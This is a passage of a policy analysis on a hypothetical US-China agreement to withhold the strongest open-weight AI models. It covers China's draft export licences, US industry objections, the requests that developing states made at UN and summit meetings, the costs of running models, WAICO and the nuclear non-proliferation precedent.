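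The government is also acquiring the legal power to withhold models. Its October proposal would require an export licence for a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached the compute threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters.

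Companies had to start registering such exports immediately. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account linked to Chinese state television and quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The licensing rules were still a draft, and the public could comment on them until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

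If China adopts the rules, it could carry out a promise to withhold its strongest models by refusing licences, without passing a new law. It could also use licences to bargain. ChinaTalk points out that China has recently used the same export list mainly for technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing.

### Why some American companies object

Many American companies also oppose limits on open models. The signatories of Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

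The letter's commercial case is that open models lower costs, let customers keep control of their data and reduce dependence on one supplier. The signatories also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Many signatories would gain from this directly. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI also signed the letter, but Axios reports that it has warned policymakers about powerful open models. A spokesperson said that OpenAI sees open source as a way to widen access, within a national framework that the company hasn't described in detail.

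The letter acknowledges that published weights carry "real and distinct risks", but it opposes "premature restrictions" and calls for protections based on demonstrated harm. This position is compatible with a release threshold based on tests of dangerous capability, but hardly with one that withholds every model for twelve months.

The signatories expect organisations to run efficient, specialised models for most work and to save frontier models for the hardest problems. If they are right, an open tier somewhat behind the frontier could meet most of that demand, and most businesses would lose fairly little under such a threshold. Their argument about defenders is harder to reconcile with withholding the strongest models, because a company under attack by a frontier model might need an equally good one immediately. Supervised access could help if it were quick and didn't depend on the company's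 size or nationality.

### What each side might ask for

A ban on publishing the strongest models would be a much bigger concession for China than for the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best models closed, so the ban would require almost no change from them and would hold back their Chinese competitors. Under a twelve-month rule, Moonshot would have had to wait about seven more months to publish K3.

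A duty to publish would burden American labs more than Chinese companies. Chinese companies already publish many of their models, while American labs would have to give away older ones that they still sell. China could therefore agree to delay its strongest releases if the United States made sure that its labs published capable models on schedule. Some Americans want such a schedule even without an agreement, to compete with Chinese models.

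China would probably ask for more than this. Open release partly makes up for China's lack of computing power, so the obvious compensation is access to more chips, which the United States has been making harder to get. China might accept a guarantee that the United States won't ban Chinese open models, or supervised access to withheld American models. It would also want credit for the open tier in developing countries, perhaps by publishing some of the models through its own organisation.

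The United States would want inspectors to confirm that Chinese labs were withholding what they had promised, and it would probably want an end to adversarial distillation. At home, it would have to satisfy both closed labs, which want protection from copying, and the signatories of the July letter, which asks policymakers not to restrict legitimate distillation. The letter also asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. Congress could provide those without China's agreement, which might make a threshold easier for the letter's signatories to accept.

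In Barrett's theory, cooperation is easier to sustain between two countries than among forty. Two countries in his model can always sustain it, because if one stops, the other does better to stop too, and both know this. But neither the United States nor China could take back weights it had already published. They could limit the damage from a breach by starting small. An American lab could publish one tested model while a Chinese lab held one back for three months, and each government could check the result before agreeing to a longer delay.

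## What recipient states want and whether the open tier provides it

Even if the United States and China agreed on everything, the forty other governments would still have to decide whether to sign. No one seems to have surveyed governments on whether they would accept limits and inspections in exchange for open models somewhat behind the frontier. The best evidence is what their ministers and diplomats have asked for at summits and at the United Nations, though they were not responding to such an offer.

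A government could judge the offer by whether the models are useful for national needs, how far they trail the frontier, whether they improve on what people can already download, what they cost to run, and whether the government has a say in setting the release threshold. It could reject an offer of useful models because it has no say in the threshold.

### Access and the capacity to build

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings (2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. There, Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. Published weights suit that request well because no supplier can take them back.

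Several speakers asked for open models at a session on the AI gaps between countries, transcribed in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). Ireland's minister said such models could widen access and support local innovation, language diversity and digital sovereignty. Bangladesh wanted investment in "lightweight, affordable, resource-efficient, open-source AI models" trained on the languages and cultures of the Global South. The transcript comes from speech-recognition software and isn't an official record, so the wording may be slightly off.

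More of the speakers wanted the capacity to build. South Africa's deputy minister said developing countries need developers and researchers as well as users. Nepal's ambassador complained that most of the Global South had always been a consumer. Algeria's telecommunications minister said a country without its own data governance, skills and computing power would have to govern a technology it couldn't shape. "It's not an inclusion, it's dependency," he said. Pakistan's minister said the problem was the unequal ability to shape rules, standards and basic infrastructure, "not a divide in access to tools."

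This is awkward for the bargain, under which states would gain access but give up part of their capacity to build. But "capacity" includes much that an agreement would not restrict. Lesotho's deputy minister, who also chairs an African Union group of experts on communications, called data the main barrier for his country, followed by skills. Guatemala and the Philippines talked about connectivity, public institutions and trained people. None of these requires training a frontier model. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 also treats infrastructure, data, skills and research as things to build alongside the use of AI.

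Some governments do want to train large models. At a session of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, countries stressed sovereign capabilities that included foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Leaders' Plenary*. But Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, said in Geneva that "mastering the full AI stack is not for everyone" and that perhaps two countries could do it. He described digital sovereignty as gradually reducing dependence by choosing a few critical areas and having several suppliers. Open weights suit his version of sovereignty much better than Algeria's.

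The most common concrete request was for money. Bangladesh and Nepal backed Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI, and Botswana's minister also asked for a global fund for developing countries. In its statement to the dialogue, South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental policy body of developing countries, called for the fund, open-source AI for local uses, and mandatory technology transfer. South Centre often supports the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, but the statement isn't a position of that group.

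Governments' joint statements are much vaguer. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration from the Indian summit (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They recognised the importance of affordable resources that would let all countries "develop, adopt and deploy AI". On openness, they agreed only that open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate", and they didn't mention open weights. The United States and China both endorsed the text, but it doesn't commit either of them to publishing anything.

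### Uses, languages and downloads

Open models could meet many of the needs these governments described, particularly in languages that companies neglect. A representative of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues told the Geneva session that only about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. A health ministry that has a model's weights can fine-tune the model for its own language.

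The computing for this is cheap. If the ministry tuned a model with 31 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, it would need about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would take roughly 1,300 hours, which would cost about $3,900 at $3 an hour. But 10 billion tokens equals tens of thousands of long books, and many languages don't have that much text in digital form. The deputy minister from Lesotho was probably right to rank data above computing power.

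Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, adapted a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen to Southeast Asian languages in late 2025. The programme's earlier models in the same series used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Singapore chose a mid-sized model it could run cheaply and kept the ability to change suppliers, much as Garcia recommends. But Singapore is rich and has plenty of engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what Nepal or Botswana could do with the same model.

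El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said in Geneva that his government had instead arranged free use of xAI's system as a tutor for every pupil in public education. The country gets a finished service immediately, without having to run servers, but xAI could withdraw it. At least one government has therefore preferred convenience to control, and an open tier that provides only files to download would have to compete with offers like this.

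The total number of downloads shows much less than these two cases. Botswana Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026) puts downloads of China's open models at more than 10 billion. That is more than one for every person alive, so it can't be a count of users. Automated software often downloads the same file repeatedly, and people try models and abandon them, but a company can also download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The total doesn't show how many downloads came from hospitals or ministries, or how many were of small models far below the frontier.

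The main uncertainty about the bargain is whether a government would admit inspectors to get open models. Even perfect adoption data would not resolve this, because downloads show only that people want models that are free and come without conditions.

### What a large model costs to run

At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. They fit on ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, with 10 gigabytes left over. The model also uses memory in each conversation to store intermediate results for the text it has already read, and 10 gigabytes would be far too little to serve a ministry. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

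Google's Gemma 4 31B is about a ninetieth of the size. Its weights take up 15.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which leaves most of a single H200 free for working memory. The table is based on an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, all year round.

| | Kimi K3 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 31 billion |
| Weights at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Fewest H200 chips that hold the weights | 10 | 1 |
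| Yearly rent for that many chips | $263,000 | $26,000 |
| Yearly rent for a practical service | $1.7 million (64 chips) | $53,000 (two chips, one as a spare) |
| Score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | 157.3 | 142.4 |

The 15-point gap equals about thirteen months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The ministry would pay roughly thirty times as much to close it, although the larger installation could also serve many more people. A general index doesn't measure how well a model writes patient letters in the ministry's own language, so the ministry would have to test both models on its own work to see whether the extra 15 points matter.

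Rent is only part of the cost. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 64 of them need about 45 kilowatts day and night, not counting cooling. The deputy minister from Lesotho said some people in his country walk long distances to charge a phone. The ministry would also need engineers to keep the system running, and it might lose them to better-paid jobs abroad.

The size of the model also affects inspection. The draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100s for undeclared chips. An H200 computes as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in memory, so a ministry could hold K3's weights on ten H200s without reaching the limit. A proper service on 64 H200s would be four times the limit. A ministry that stayed with the small model could keep its chips undeclared.

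States without chips can pay a hosting company for each request. Open weights help here too, because several companies can offer the same model and compete on price. But the ministry would again be sending its patients' data to someone else's computers and depending on a supplier, though one it could replace.

### What the agreement would add or take away

Bangladesh's request for light, efficient models in neglected languages is the easiest for the signatories to meet. Such models would be new even with K3 available for free, and publishing them would add little risk. The frontier states could pay for them directly, and the main expense would be collecting text and speech in those languages.

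The agreement could leave recipient states with worse access to the strongest open models. If a twelve-month rule had bound Chinese companies, recipient states would have waited about seven months longer for K3. They would be accepting inspections and training limits, yet getting the best open models later than they would without the agreement.

Recipient states might still accept the agreement if they expected the free supply of models to end. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China reports speculation that Chinese companies won't be able to publish their models for much longer, partly because they will need revenue to cover the high cost of frontier training. A duty to publish would protect recipient states against that.

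A simple calculation shows how worried a state would have to be that Chinese companies will stop publishing. Suppose the lag stays at five months if they continue but grows to 24 months if they stop. If the chance that they stop is q, the expected lag without an agreement is 5 + 19q months, which exceeds twelve months when q is more than 37%. The 24-month figure is invented. The calculation also leaves out the burden of the state's own duties, so a real government would need to be more worried than this, and it assumes that the frontier states would keep their promise to publish.

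How much a state should care about the lag depends on what it uses the models for. A model that reads X-rays well is just as useful when a better one exists elsewhere. But the lag can matter when the state's workers compete with foreign ones. The Philippines has well over a million people working in outsourced services such as call centres, and some may lose their jobs if foreign competitors can use a model that is a year better, even though the model available in Manila is improving too. Similarly, a hospital network may become less secure if attackers have newer tools, even as its own tools improve.

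States with large data centres would view the offer differently. There are few of them, since the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but others are trying to join them. Oman's representative told the Geneva session that his country was developing hubs of several gigawatts for AI and high-performance computing. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, one gigawatt would support about 700,000 chips.

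A country like that could easily run K3, and it could probably train a large model as well. The training limits would therefore deprive it of a real opportunity, and inspectors would spend far more time there than in Nepal. It might also attract foreign developers who wanted to train outside the agreement, so its signature is more valuable to the frontier states. They would probably have to offer it something other than free models, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or a licence to train under inspection.

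### China's offer without restraint

Governments that want help with AI can already turn to the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). It describes most of the 37 as countries from Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, South Africa, Algeria, Pakistan and Oman.

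Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement's aims include making AI technologies and services more accessible, and Article 3 restricts the organisation's work to civilian AI. The same article lists the organisation's functions, which include matching members' needs with suppliers, building skills, aligning technical standards and encouraging "joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". The list contains no duty to publish a model, so China could stop all open releases without breaking any obligation that Magliveras describes.

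President Xi Jinping supported open source in general terms when he opened the World AI Conference the next day, but his firm promises were for other kinds of help. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups and let 30 countries use a weather-warning system. If about 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. A speaker in Geneva from a Philippine group that has trained over 400,000 people warned that local governments often have no budget to hire people who complete training.

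MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the conference chair's statement addressed both parts of the bargain, highlighting open-source development and urging countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models. MLex's summary doesn't connect the two.

| | WAICO | The bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | General encouragement of open source | A duty to publish models below the threshold |
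| Members' main duties | Annual contributions to the budget | Inspections, export rules and limits on training |
| How members decide | By consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote | Not settled |
| Leaving | At least a year's notice | Not settled |

WAICO requires very little of its members. Magliveras finds no membership criteria in its agreement, and contributions would depend on what each country can afford. A government choosing between WAICO and the frontier states' offer would probably join WAICO and keep downloading Chinese models. The frontier states have to offer something better, and a firm duty to publish is the main thing that could make their offer better.

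The two aren't mutually exclusive, though. If China joined the restraint agreement, it could deliver some of the benefits through WAICO and get the credit it wants. The United States would be unlikely to pay for benefits delivered in China's name, so each frontier state might run its own programme.

### A say in the threshold

Bangladesh's representative told the Geneva session that the least developed countries must become "co-authors" of AI governance rather than "recipients of decisions made elsewhere". A release threshold negotiated by the United States and China alone would be such a decision, and countries with weak defences would bear most of the risk.

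WAICO gives its members votes. A meeting needs two-thirds of the members present, so if all 37 signatories ratified, 25 could hold a meeting, and 17 of those could pass a decision if members failed to reach consensus. But those votes would concern the organisation's own programmes, and China's commerce ministry would still decide which Chinese models need export licences.

American officials have shown little interest in sharing such decisions. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the Indian summit, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The United States has since opened a dialogue with China on AI risks, but it doesn't include any recipient state.

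A vote also does little for a government that can't judge the evidence. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab, argued in Geneva that developing countries are bringing AI systems into public services while neglecting the ability to evaluate them. She thinks some dependence is inevitable and that what matters is whether a country can manage it on its own terms. By that standard, money for testing institutes might help recipient states more than a larger share of the votes would.

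Technical standards are a partial precedent for sharing control. An official of the International Electrotechnical Commission said that more than a third of the countries on its joint AI committee are developing economies, and that every country has an equal seat. But powerful states can share control over writing standards more easily because companies can usually ignore them. Those states would find it much harder to let forty other countries decide whether an American or Chinese company may publish its model.

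### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also gave most states access to a technology while keeping its most dangerous form for a few. Five countries could keep nuclear weapons, and the rest promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and the parties agreed to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

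Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. A plant that does this to make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so a state can get close to a weapon while using its right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 India, which hadn't signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be cautious about selling technology for enrichment and for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

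In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that didn't already have a working full-scale plant. States were already divided into those with and without nuclear weapons, and this would have also divided them into those with and without such plants. Non-aligned countries had long complained that export restrictions violated Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and even some members of the group resisted Bush's plan. In 2011 the group adopted a list of conditions for buyers instead. Brazil and Argentina, which had refused one of the stricter inspection agreements, secured wording that recognised their own joint inspection system.

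In the AI bargain, a published model is like imported nuclear fuel, and the compute to train a new one is like an enrichment plant. Recipient states would get the models and accept limits on the compute. They would be in a better position than a fuel importer in one respect, because a supplier can stop delivering uranium but can't recall published weights. However, an old model falls further behind newer ones, whereas a reactor that receives the same fuel each year keeps producing the same electricity.

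Some states have accepted such terms. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment on its own soil in return for nuclear cooperation, and it later built four large reactors. But it also obtained a promise that it could ask to renegotiate if the United States gave another country in the region better terms. Saudi Arabia, which is also wealthy and close to Washington, spent years resisting a similar commitment.

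### Whether a lower tier would be acceptable

One view is that recipient states should judge the open tier by what it does for them. If a free model helps a clinic treat more patients, it does so whether or not a better model exists in California. Governments often behave as if they agree. El Salvador was willing to rely on a company's closed system, and Singapore built on whichever open model suited it. The nuclear treaty also supports this view, since nearly every country has joined and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 despite complaints about discrimination.

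Non-nuclear states had a reason to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty besides help with reactors, because it gave each of them some assurance that its neighbours wouldn't build bombs either. An AI agreement would offer similar reassurance only if governments feared what their neighbours might train. At present, most governments have more reason to fear attacks that use American or Chinese models than attacks that use models their neighbours trained.

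The opposing view is that a permanent lower tier is unacceptable however good its models are. India took a similar position on nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, published an article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let it buy civilian nuclear technology. Other large countries may conclude that they can also refuse to join and still get access later. AI also affects far more of an economy than uranium enrichment does, so a country has more to lose by accepting a permanent limit.

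Both views are probably right about different states. For a government that can't afford 64 chips, a ban on huge training runs is a remote concern, and free computing, trained staff and good models in its own languages could well be enough. For India or Brazil, and perhaps for Oman in a few years, the limit would hinder something they are trying to do. Fewer states would object, but their refusal would do the most damage.

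The frontier states could reduce that objection by opening the upper tier to any country that met the same conditions for security, testing and inspection, which the United States and China would also have to meet. The suppliers' group later took this approach, using published conditions instead of a list of favoured countries. It would also mean more frontier developers to inspect and more copies of dangerous weights to guard, which the limits were supposed to prevent. The frontier states might accept a few more developers under those conditions, but they are unlikely to accept a dozen.

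Negotiators could learn more about these preferences before drafting anything by asking officials in the forty states to choose between specific packages. One package might offer a model six months behind the frontier with no vote on the threshold, and another a model twelve months behind with a vote, free computing and money for a testing institute. If officials mostly chose the second, the frontier states would learn that they could keep the longer delay by offering other benefits in return.
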